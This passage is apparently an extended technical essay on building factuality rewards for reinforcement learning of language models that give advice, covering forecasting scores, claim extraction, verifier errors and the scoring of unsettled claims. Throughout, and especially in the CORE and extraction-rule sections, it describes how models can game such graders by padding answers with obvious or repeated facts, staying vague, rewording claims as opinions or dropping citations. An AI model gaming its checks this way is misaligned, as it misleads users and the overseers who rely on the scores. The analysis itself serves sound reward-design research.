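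Standard GRPO pushed the model toward certainty in this work because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model writes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't. The 90% forecast therefore does better on average, since a tenth of 0.19 is more than nine-tenths of 0.01. But the division makes both gaps the same size, so the 100% forecast does better on average because it scores higher nine times out of ten. Turtel and colleagues found that 39% of the GRPO model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 8% without the division.

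Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much the luck in outcomes slows learning. A small model solved arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward measured closeness to the correct answer. In another, the program treated the correct answer as a percentage chance, tossed a coin weighted that way, and rewarded closeness to the result, either 0 or 100. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of problems right in the first version and 65% in the second, which was no better than when it was rewarded only for formatting. On real resolved questions, Levy's models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy added a note in October 2026 saying these experiments had used the standard-deviation division, which weakens the case against training on outcomes.

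Levy had more success using Polymarket's current price as the target, which removes the luck in how events turn out and the wait for them to resolve. But the model then learns to predict traders' opinions, and no such market exists for most claims in personal advice. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) found that models that could see the market price converged on it without reliably beating it, so the team hid the price. They trained a model on 2,113 resolved questions, letting it search only for material from before each question's cutoff date. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and how often events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions, its Brier score was 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both are slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. The team had chosen questions on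 which the market was undecided, but the market price still scored 0.189.

Resolved questions are easier to get than they used to be. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news. Bosse and colleagues had models write 1,499 questions and resolve them a few months later. An expert rechecked 100 and found four errors. All these questions resolve far sooner than S4, and skill on them may not carry over to ten-year forecasts.

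The verifier can check S4 now against a base rate by counting how often US stocks have beaten 6.5% a year over past ten-year periods and judging whether "probably" fits. But a century has only ten separate decades. If stocks beat 6.5% in seven of them, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so the verifier should reject only forecasts far from the historical rate. It should also accept a departure from that rate when the answer gives a checkable reason, such as unusually high share prices.

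The remaining option is to score only the reasons. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a model grade each stage of a forecaster's research, including its evidence, inferences and the basis for its probabilities. The grader did not see the outcome, and fabricated facts earned −1. This training improved the Brier score on 126 Polymarket questions from 0.162 to 0.147, while the market scored 0.134. The same rewards with GRPO reached only 0.160.

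The team argues for ignoring outcomes partly because of results from 150 forecasting attempts by leading models. Attempts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without, which the researchers take as proof that bad reasoning can't be detected from outcomes. It could also mean that the errors they looked for don't affect accuracy much. In that case, a grader that scores the reasons may be rewarding forecasts that only look careful. For S4, it seems safer to verify the facts given as reasons, compare the stated chance with the base rate, and use outcome-based training only for questions that resolve soon.

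### Reference dates and stale evidence

Whether a dated claim is judged true depends on the reference date, the day on which the claim has to be true. Suppose a developer collects the mortgage question in March, when the rate on new mortgages is 4.8%, and the model answers it during training in September, when the rate is 6.4%. S5 is true in March but false in September. The designer has to choose one date, state it in the prompt to define "now" for the model, and give the same date to the verifier.

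S3 ("US stocks have returned about 10% a year over the past century") is much less sensitive to the reference date. If stocks returned 10% a year for 99 years and then fell 30% in one, the hundred-year average would still be about 9.5%. The stated period matters more. "Since 2000" could give a very different figure from "over the past century". Leaving out dividends or subtracting inflation could also change the figure a lot. The verifier should check the claim against the period the answer names. "In March, mortgage rates were below 5%" then stays true in September, but the preference judge has to notice that it is little use by that time.

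Stored evidence can also cause errors. A pipeline that saves search results to cut costs might keep a March page listing rates at 4.8%, which would still support S5 in September. The age limit for saved pages should depend on the claim, such as days for a mortgage rate and perhaps a year for a century of returns. A program should enforce the limit because models may overlook dates. In Khatri and colleagues' tests of the eleven cheaper models, publication dates made no measurable difference to how the models classified conflicts. The models' scores for recognizing outdated information ranged from 27.5 to 72.7 out of 100.

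Evidence can also be too new. If the reference date is in March, a September article might wrongly refute S5 or reveal the result of a forecast. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the cutoff, and had Claude Haiku judge whether each remaining result revealed later information. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find leaks in their test questions because the search service could misdate articles. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) left sixteen months between the last training outcome and the first test forecast.

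### What "not enough evidence" should be worth

A verifier limited to "true" and "false" has to guess when evidence is missing. Adding "not enough evidence" lets it decline, but the designer then has to decide how many points that verdict earns. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, without search, on 61,514 claims from professional fact-checkers. The models could answer true, false or "no verdict". GPT-4o was right on 73.3% of the claims it judged but gave no verdict on 43.0%. GPT-3.5 was right on 69.4% of the claims it judged and gave no verdict on 16.6%. Which model ranks higher depends on how "no verdict" is scored.

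| "No verdict" is | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Best strategy for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as right | 84.8% | 74.5% | Never rule |
| Counted as wrong | 41.8% | 57.9% | Always guess |
| Dropped | 73.3% | 69.4% | Rule only on the easiest claims |

Models avoid "conflicting" and "not enough evidence." Xu mentions that this may be because common training and tests give an admission of uncertainty the same score as a wrong answer, as in the middle row.

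How researchers score claims that get no clear verdict can affect what they conclude about dated claims. Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024), in *Global-Liar*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 600 statements, half of them from after the models' training data ended. The odds of a correct verdict were about half as high for the later statements. Saju and colleagues found the reverse: GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.6% on claims made before its cutoff and 80.5% on claims made after it. Mirza and colleagues counted "unclear" as wrong, and the models gave that answer more often for later statements. Saju and colleagues left claims with no verdict out of their accuracy figures. This may explain part of the disagreement, though the claims and models also differed.

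Mirza and colleagues also report that models did much better with the "unclear" option than without it, but this doesn't show that the option improves the other verdicts. They took the forced true-or-false scores only from statements that the models had previously called unclear, which were presumably harder.

The same three scoring choices affect the model that writes the advice. Suppose its answer has factual precision P and it could add one more claim. The evidence will support the claim with probability s, refute it with probability r, and settle nothing with probability n. Algebra gives the condition under which adding the claim raises expected precision. The example uses an answer with P = 0.75 and a claim with s = 0.30, r = 0.05 and n = 0.65, which might be a remark about a little-known lender.

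| "Not enough evidence" is | Add the claim if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as right | s + n > P | 0.95, so add it |
| Counted as wrong | s > P | 0.30, so leave it out |
| Dropped | s ÷ (s + r) > P | 0.86, so add it |

Counting the verdict as right rewards the model for claims that nobody can check. Counting it as wrong discourages those claims, but also true and useful ones that few web pages discuss. Dropping it still lets in the example claim, which has only a 30% chance of support, so this option is less neutral than it looks.

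Partial credit is a compromise in which each unsettled claim earns c points. A claim is then worth adding when s + c × n is above P. Dropping unsettled claims gives the same condition as setting c equal to P, so a lower c mildly penalizes them. With c at 0.5, the remark about the lender scores 0.625 and is not worth adding, but a claim with s = 0.60 and n = 0.35 scores 0.775 and is. Partial credit also makes deleting the false claim S5 better than replacing it with something uncheckable. Deleting S5 raises the mortgage answer's precision from 0.75 to 1, while replacing it raises the score only to 0.875 with half credit. If unsettled claims count as right or are dropped, replacing S5 does as well as deleting it.

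## Extracting claims from an answer

Factual precision divides by T, the number of claims in an answer, so an extractor, usually a language model with a prompt, first has to list the claims. Its designer decides how finely to split sentences, how much surrounding text to copy into each claim, how to handle ambiguous sentences, whether to leave out opinions, and whether to count a repeated fact every time it appears. Each choice changes the score of the same text, and so changes what a model learns to write.

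### Whole sentences or smaller pieces

An extractor could treat S1 ("Paying down the mortgage earns you a certain 6.5% before tax") as one claim or split it into three: that the return is 6.5%, that it is certain, and that the figure is before tax. With one claim per checkable sentence, the mortgage answer has a precision of 3/4. Splitting S1 into three raises that to 5/6, because S1, which is true, then counts three times as much as the false sentence about mortgage rates.

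Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much FActScore results depend on the extractor. They used seven extractors to score existing biographies, 500 from each of twelve language models. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% across the extractors.

Most of that spread comes from one extractor, which relied on a grammatical parser. It turned the phrase "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", and the original sentences supported only 86% of its claims. The other six extractors, all prompted language models, gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%. The parser also changed the ranking: GPT-4's biographies came third with the parser but first with each of the six prompts. A changed ranking harms training more than a lower average does, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

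The number of claims varied much more than precision did. One prompt extracted 20.2 claims per biography and another extracted 43.5, yet both gave an average score of 33.0%. Switching from the first prompt to the second would leave a reward based only on precision about the same, but would roughly double one that also counts supported claims (the detail level, F). A designer who changes the extractor therefore also has to reset the weight on detail.

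Researchers disagree about how small a claim should be. Wanner and colleagues prefer the smallest possible claims because a verifier can then locate an error exactly. Their example decompositions follow Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, so each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that it is unclear where to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but an extractor could keep splitting and produce "California exists". They also cite earlier studies in which smaller claims did not consistently improve fact-checking.

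The second view seems safer for a training reward because each unnecessary split of a true sentence adds an easy point. A reasonable rule is to split a sentence only where the pieces could get different verdicts and the difference would matter to the reader. Under this rule, "certain" in S1 should be its own claim because it is false for an adjustable-rate loan.

Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim, whatever its size, against the sentence it came from and discarding it if the sentence doesn't support it. This helps avoid penalizing an answer for the extractor's mistakes. With the prompt that found 43.5 claims per biography, the check removed only 1.2 of them.

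### How much context to restore

The verifier receives claims one at a time, so each has to make sense on its own. S2 ("That saves you about $1,300 in the first year") can't be checked until the extractor replaces "That" with "Putting $20,000 toward a 6.5% mortgage".

Other missing context is harder to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a text about a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" can look complete even though it leaves out the context of electric vehicles. A search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the verifier would then reject a broader claim than the one in the text. But a claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount in George W. Bush's election needs no further detail, because only one court fits.

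Metropolitansky and Larson therefore judge context by its effect on the verdict. A language model rewrites each short claim with as much context as possible. A program then searches for evidence on the short and full versions separately and compares the two verdicts. With Google searches, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of the claims from their extractor, Claimify, and for 11.9% to 13.0% of the claims from three others. For another 7.9% of Claimify's claims, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" might pass because of a page about someone who designs buildings, when the text was about Stephen Miller's role in immigration policy. Some of these mismatches may be due to chance, since two searches can return different pages.

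In advice, the most important context is often a condition. "If your lender charges no fee for early repayment, this saves you $1,300" is true, but without the condition it is false for some borrowers. Dropping the condition during extraction therefore penalizes the model for careful advice.

Claims in longer answers can also depend on a citation in an earlier sentence. A report might cite a source for the efficiency of a new solar cell, then explain the improvement in the next sentence without repeating the citation. In *DEER* (2026), a benchmark for expert reports written by AI systems, Han, Kim and colleagues found that only 62.5% of the verifiable claims in the reports they evaluated had their own citation. A verifier that followed only explicit citations could therefore directly check at most that share. They added a step called semantic back-tracking, in which a language model identifies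 the earlier sentence that a claim depends on and the claim inherits that sentence's citations. This raised coverage to about 91%, though the verifier still has to confirm that the inherited source supports the claim.

If a claim needs a source but the program can't recover one, DEER labels the claim non-verifiable and doesn't check it against evidence. One example is the uncited statement that solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The benchmark separately measures whether claims come with evidence, so the omission can still lower the score. A training reward without such a measure would let a model avoid the check by leaving out the citation. The verifier should search for evidence itself when a claim, such as S5, has no citation.

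### Sentences with more than one meaning

Claimify looks for two kinds of ambiguity. The first concerns what words refer to. In "They will update the policy next year", it may be unclear who "they" are, which policy the writer means, and which year "next year" is. The second arises when a sentence's grammar allows two readings. Suppose a text reports that John described the support he had received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The phrase about mentorship could be a checkable report of what John said or the writer's own interpretation.

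Claimify uses a model to predict whether a group of readers would probably agree on the right reading of a sentence, given the question and the nearby text. If they would, the model rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. Otherwise, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately the model detects ambiguity.

When evaluating a finished answer, it makes sense to drop an ambiguous sentence, because a verdict on the wrong reading could be worse than none. During training, however, the same rule rewards vagueness. For example, "They have cut them again, so new mortgages cost less than 5%" contains the same false figure as S5. If the extractor can't tell who cut what, the sentence isn't scored, and the mortgage answer's precision rises from 0.75 to 1. It would be better to keep the clear part and check it. If that isn't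 possible, the designer could give the sentence partial credit, like any other claim that evidence can't settle, so that being vague earns less than deleting the false figure.

### Leaving out what evidence can't settle

Before it looks for ambiguity, Claimify runs a step called selection. A language model reads each sentence along with the question and some surrounding text, and does one of three things:

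1. If nothing in the sentence is verifiable, it discards the sentence.
2. If only part is verifiable, it rewrites the sentence to keep that part.
3. If everything is verifiable, it returns the sentence unchanged.

Keeping only the factual part of a sentence matters most for advice. Selection should reduce "Because mortgage rates are now below 5%, I would pay down the mortgage" to "Mortgage rates are now below 5%". An extractor that could only keep or discard whole sentences would either fact-check the recommendation along with the rate or leave the rate unchecked, even if it was wrong.

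Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators, one of them an author, marked which of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.44 when they began practicing, but it had reached 0.72 by the last round. About 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a claim.

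The researchers also tested whether each extractor captured the right details. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two verifiable details and one opinion, "iconic". An extractor that returned "The American flag is iconic" would have correctly identified a sentence with a factual claim but missed both verifiable details. To measure this, the researchers had a language model split each sentence into details and label each one verifiable or not, then used a second prompt to check which details the extracted claims covered. All the extractors ran on the same version of GPT-4o. DnD, in the last row, splits sentences and restores context in a single prompt.

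| Extractor | Factual sentences that yielded claims | Other sentences correctly skipped | Verifiable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% | 92.2% |

SAFE and DnD extracted something from almost every sentence, whether or not it contained a fact. VeriScore rarely extracted an opinion but missed nearly half of the verifiable details. Claimify had the best balance, classifying 91.8% of sentences correctly. The original text supported 99% of Claimify's claims, about the same as for VeriScore.

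The comparison somewhat favors Claimify because the annotators' labels used the same idea of a factual claim as Claimify's prompts, and SAFE and DnD had no instructions for sentences without facts. The test also used ordinary answers that nobody had optimized against Claimify. It still missed about an eighth of their verifiable details, and a model in training could learn to write more of whatever it misses.

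Lists were another weak point for Claimify, which matters because chatbots often give advice in lists. An item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be something a company did or something it ought to do. The line that introduces the list usually makes this clear, but Claimify received only a few preceding sentences in these tests, so that line may have been missing from its input. An extractor for advice should always receive a list's introduction with each item.

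### Why medical answers are harder

Most early extractors used biographies for their examples and tests, but medical answers contain more instructions, conditions and reassurance than biographies do. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors extractors make on medical answers into seven types. The examples below are from that paper or close to ones in it.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
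|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The claim describes a private event or offers comfort | "I spoke to your doctor" |
| Hallucinated | The claim adds something the sentence didn't assert | "The tests are rare", from "If the tests are rare…" |
| Incomplete | The claim loses a condition or qualifier | "They may recommend a specialist", without the "if" |
| Incorrectly structured | The claim is an instruction, or is buried in a clause such as "They said…" | "Take ibuprofen for your pain" |
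| Context-dependent | The claim refers to something outside itself | "Ice is good for this situation" |
| Redundant | The claim repeats another with small changes | "Quick weight loss is not healthy" and "Quick weight loss is never healthy" |
| Omitted | The extractor misses important information | An answer full of medical facts yields no claims |

MedScore's extractor, also called MedScore, has eight worked examples and instructions that cover these problems. It turns advice into statements that a verifier can compare with medical literature. From one crude online answer about losing weight fast, it extracted the claim that starving oneself is not considered a healthy method, while VeriScore extracted no claims.

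The team compared the extractors on 300 chatbot answers, which a language model had produced by expanding doctors' replies on Reddit. FActScore's extractor found 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. Two annotators judged every claim from three of the answers. They considered 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid (19%), compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 (72%) and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three answers are too few for precise percentages, but the differences in the number of claims hold across all 300. VeriScore returned no claims for 14.67% of the chatbot answers and 53.69% of the answers in a second collection, written by ordinary users of Yahoo! Answers. Some of the Yahoo! answers contained nothing to check, such as one that consisted of the word "powder".

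These differences affected scores far more than they had for biographies. When GPT-4o judged the claims from its own knowledge, the same chatbot answers averaged 32% with FActScore's extractor, 70% with MedScore and 82% with VeriScore. These averages exclude answers with no claims. A training program can't exclude them, because it has to score every answer. Scoring them 1 would let the model earn full marks by avoiding facts, while scoring them 0 would give the worst possible score to a purely personal reply that needed no facts. If they instead got a middling factual score, perhaps the average for that question, their ranking would depend on the preference score.

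### Repeated and obvious facts

A model can also raise its precision by surrounding false claims with easy true ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect FActScore by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

They trained models to exploit this. Starting from a few handwritten examples, they generated one set of texts full of vague, obvious facts and another that mostly repeated easy facts in different words. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on each set, then scored each model's writing with and without Core, their method for filtering claims.

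| Mistral's writing | Biographies (FActScore) | With Core | Medical answers (SAFE) | With Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% on biographies by stating the obvious. With Core, it scored 0.7%. Padding raised scores only slightly for the medical answers, where the ordinary score was already high.

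In another test, the team falsified about half of the facts that Wikipedia supported in ordinary biographies. After they added enough obvious or repetitive sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals, but this never happened when they used Core.

Core works between extraction and verification. The designer first writes, or has a language model write, a list of "bleached" claims that are true of nearly everything in the domain, such as "this person breathes". Each extracted claim then gets a weight for how surprising it is to someone who knows only those:

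weight = −log P(claim, given the bleached claims)

A small model estimates the probability separately for each bleached claim, and Core uses the estimate that makes the extracted claim least surprising. Core then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails (guarantees the truth of) another and at least a fixed share of the claims follow from the text they came from. Only the chosen claims go to the verifier.

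Suppose the mortgage answer contained three claims about stocks, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Claim | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| US stocks have returned about 10% a year over the past century | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| US stocks have made money over the past century | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Share prices can fall | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The first claim entails the second, so Core can keep only one of them, and it keeps the first because its weight is higher. The third doesn't conflict with either, but Core can remove claims like it by subtracting a small amount, say 0.05, from every weight. This makes the third claim's weight negative, so only the first claim counts.

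The weights also discourage a model from covering every possibility when it doesn't know the answer. If an extractor lists "the coin lands heads", "the coin lands tails" and "the coin lands heads and tails", Core keeps only the impossible third claim, and the score is 0 instead of 50%. This works only if the extractor produces the combined claim.

Core has to test every pair of claims for entailment in both directions, which means 253 pairs for an answer with 23 claims. A small classifier can do this, and Jiang and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal.

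Surprising claims aren't necessarily useful. The founding date of an index fund is hard to guess, so it gets a high weight even if the user has no reason to care. Core has an optional relevance check that sets the weight of off-topic claims to zero, and a reward for advice would need this check.

Core also can't repair a poor list of claims. When Huang and colleagues applied it to MedScore's output, it removed 40% of the claims from the chatbot answers and 52% from the Yahoo! answers, but it removed valid and invalid claims at similar rates. In the three annotated answers, the share of valid claims rose only from 72% to 73%. Core would probably give a high weight to an unverifiable claim like "I spoke to your doctor", because nobody could predict it from general medical facts. A designer should remove unverifiable claims first and use Core only to filter out repetition and trivia.

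Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model partly for covering a checklist of verified facts, from which a language model has removed duplicates and minor points. Repeating a checklist fact therefore does not increase the coverage reward. Another part of the reward averages a truthfulness score over all the claims in the answer, including duplicates and minor points, so obvious claims can still raise it. A length penalty limits how much a model can pad its answers, which models do when training rewards it.

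### What two extraction rules reward

The simplest extractor treats every sentence as a claim, so it extracts eight from the mortgage answer. The evidence supports S1, S2, S3 and S6, the last because many financial advisers recommend a reserve of about six months. The evidence doesn't support the forecast (S4), the false rate (S5), the remark about losing sleep (S7) or the recommendation (S8). Precision is therefore 4/8, or 0.50. An extractor that takes only the checkable sentences (S1, S2, S3 and S5) gives a precision of 0.75, as before.

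The 0.25 difference between the two scores matters less for training than how each score responds when the model changes its answer.

| Change to the answer | Every sentence | Checkable sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Delete the false rate (S5) | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Delete the recommendation (S8) | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Delete S4, S7 and S8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Replace S8 with a true remark about what other borrowers do | 0.63 | 0.80 |
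| Add five obvious true facts | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Under the first rule, the model gains as much reward by deleting the recommendation as by deleting the false rate. It can gain even more by also deleting the forecast and the remark about sleep, which leaves a list of facts and one piece of conventional advice. This makes the rule unsuitable for mixed tasks.

The second rule gives the largest reward for the correction the designer wants, and deleting the recommendation doesn't raise the score. But replacing the recommendation with "Many homeowners make extra payments" still raises it, and so does padding the answer.

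Some extraction prompts include the second rule as an instruction. Li and colleagues prompt a model to extract objectively verifiable facts and exclude any "subjective judgment, evaluation, or opinion". To reduce the compute needed for extraction enough to use it in training, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,187 examples that a large model produced by following Claimify's method.

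Taken literally, that instruction also removes evaluations such as "This fund's fees are excessive," which can then go unchecked even if the fees are among the lowest on the market. But "This fund charges 1.5% a year" gets checked, and the model loses points if the real figure is 0.15%. An extractor like this rewards a model for criticizing a fund without giving numbers, and more generally for rewording claims as opinions. Claimify's option of rewriting mixed sentences doesn't help here, since a verifier can't check "excessive" until someone replaces it with a definite standard.

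Li and colleagues set the truthfulness score to zero when an answer contains no claims, which prevents a model from avoiding facts entirely. But one safe claim is enough to avoid the zero, so an answer whose only fact was the $1,300 of interest saved could fill the rest with opinion and get nearly full marks for truthfulness. Their checklist counters this by rewarding coverage, but it also contains only facts. Apart from penalties for length and format, the rest of their reward is a general preference score with a weight of 0.1, against a total of 1 for the factual parts. That may be enough for the factual questions they tested, but for advice it would leave a model little incentive to recommend anything.

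An extractor for mixed tasks should return one list of the claims to verify and another of the text it left out, with the reason for each omission. The preference judge can then examine the second list closely and send back any sentence that does contain a factual claim.

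## Checking the claims, and the errors a model can exploit

Once the extractor has listed the claims in an answer, the verifier decides which of them count toward the score. For "Mortgage rates are now below 5%" (S5), it might search the web, read ten short results and answer "unsupported". Its designer chooses where it looks for evidence, how many searches it makes, what question it answers about the results, and which model answers it. These choices affect how often the verifier is wrong and whether a model in training can learn to cause the errors.

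### Evidence, searches and the question asked

FActScore can reject true claims because it relies on a single Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty, which doesn't say who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore therefore rejects the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed it, even though the film's own page confirms it. Their alternative, BAFE, tries a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search if the page doesn't support the claim, while SAFE runs five searches for every claim. To compare the three methods, annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies, and the team counted how often each method matched the majority judgment.

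| Method | Evidence | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | Five searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and the snippets sometimes lacked the context needed to read them correctly. But the test covered only biographies, and a verifier checking this week's mortgage rates should start somewhere other than Wikipedia. A false claim can also pass at either of BAFE's two steps.

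In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) switched VeriScore's evidence for biographies from web search to the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote at length, and the models' ranking changed. The switch changed scores more than any of the five training methods the team compared.

Searching also has to be affordable at training scale. VeriScore runs one search per claim, or about 23 for a typical answer, and Rajendhran and colleagues put the cost at just under two cents per answer. With GRPO groups of 64 answers, each training question requires nearly 1,500 searches and costs $1.10. VeriFastScore saves about 40% by searching once per sentence, but a vague sentence makes a poor query, and the results are often only loosely relevant.

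The designer also decides whether the verifier checks for evidence that supports a claim or evidence that contradicts it. The two checks give different results only when the evidence doesn't address the claim. In that case, a verifier that requires support rejects the claim even if it is true, while one that looks for contradictions accepts it even if it is invented. Chen, Asai and colleagues' verifier looks for contradictions, so it doesn't stop a model from inventing details that nobody has written about. A verifier can also run both checks and return "not enough evidence" when it finds neither support nor contradiction.

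### Two verifiers, one set of claims

The choice of judge matters as much as the choice of evidence. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) studied Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that writes advice from Reddit users' comments. Two models checked whether the comments supported 2,000 claims from its answers. MiniCheck, a model built for this task, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, which is about four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's flags but less than a third of MiniCheck's. Some of the claims were recommendations, which probably left more room for disagreement.

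Financial advice had the highest share of unsupported claims of the four topics tested under both verifiers, at 37.5% with MiniCheck and 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. So a comparison can hold across verifiers even when the absolute rates differ. That is mildly encouraging for GRPO, which only compares answers, although ranking four topics is much easier than ranking several answers to one question.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI-written research summaries. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% with a lenient verifier to 14–18% with a strict one. On 300 cited sentences, three verifiers agreed closely about which citations were supported (0.90 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but not about which were unsupported (0.27 to 0.30). This is a problem for training because a factual reward can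 correct a model only when the verifier flags its false claims.

### False positives, false negatives and J

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a false claim that it accepts, and a false negative is a true claim that it rejects. Let FP be the share of false claims that it accepts and FN the share of true claims that it rejects. If a fraction p of an answer's claims are true, the factual precision that the verifier reports will on average be

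p × (1 − FN) + (1 − p) × FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × p

The factor in brackets is J:

J = 1 − FP − FN

GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant FP. What remains is the true difference between answers, multiplied by J. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If J is 0, the verdicts carry no information about truth, and if J is negative, the verifier favors false claims. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation then rescales the result again.)

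Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested models that read a claim alongside a source document. Two of the models each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, so FN is 0.11, FP is 0.33 and J is 0.56. Three of the four claims in the mortgage answer are true, so such a verifier would on average report a precision of 0.33 + 0.56 × 0.75 = 0.75, which is correct only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. If the model being scored deletes S5, true precision rises to 1 but reported precision rises only to 0.89, so the model is rewarded 0.14 for an improvement of 0.25.

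Single comparisons are noisier than these averages. If errors are independent across claims, the corrected answer will outscore the original about 60% of the time, tie with it 16% of the time and lose 24% of the time. Training will still favor the corrected answer, but it needs more samples. A low J also makes facts matter less in a combined reward, because it shrinks differences in the factual score but not in the preference score. Dividing the factual score by J would restore the balance but also magnify the noise.

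Fact-checking benchmarks often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. J is twice that figure minus 1. Hobbs and Hinson's full system, which combines three models, scored 79.5% on 29,320 claims (a J of about 0.59), level with the best published system in November 2026. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to professionals' questions in their own fields, the leading systems all scored about 60%, a J of about 0.2. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but these verifiers were given the source document, whereas a verifier for advice also has to find its evidence.

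### Which way fact-checkers err

One of VeriFastScore's authors audited 401 of its verdicts by hand and found errors in about 34 (8.5%). Of those errors, 76% were false positives, which tended to occur when the evidence matched the claim's topic but concerned a similar name, another place or another time. For example, a page about mortgage rates in a different country could get S5 accepted. The author judged each verdict against the retrieved evidence, so if a true claim failed because the search had missed the right page, the audit would not count that as an error.

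Amatya and colleagues found the opposite tendency in VeriScore, the system whose verdicts VeriFastScore learned to imitate. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If VeriScore accepted 100 claims and rejected 100 at those rates, it would accept 97 true claims and 3 false ones, and reject 35 true claims and 65 false ones. That gives an FP of 3/68, or about 0.04, an FN of 35/132, or about 0.27, and a J of 0.69. The true J is probably lower, because these figures leave out the 22% of claims on which the researchers disagreed, which were harder to judge.

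Error rates also depend on the kind of mistake being reviewed. *One note in three* (2026) looked for errors in notes written by three AI systems that doctors use to record appointments. A panel of models from two families reviewed each suspected error. It confirmed 32.2% of suspected dose errors but only 6.1% of 1,284 suspected omissions. The two families agreed on 86.2% of all cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.44 because both rejected most of them. A reviewer can check a dose against the text, but for an omission it must also judge whether the missing fact mattered. Many of the suspected omissions may have been false alarms, but if such a panel supplied a training reward, a model would be much less likely to be penalized for leaving out a dose than for getting it wrong.

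### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. They concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors.

An error is random if its likelihood depends on nothing about the question or answer except whether the answer is correct. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when every reward was right. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. A drift penalty can also make a run with random errors level off at a lower score than a run without them, so training for longer may not close the gap.

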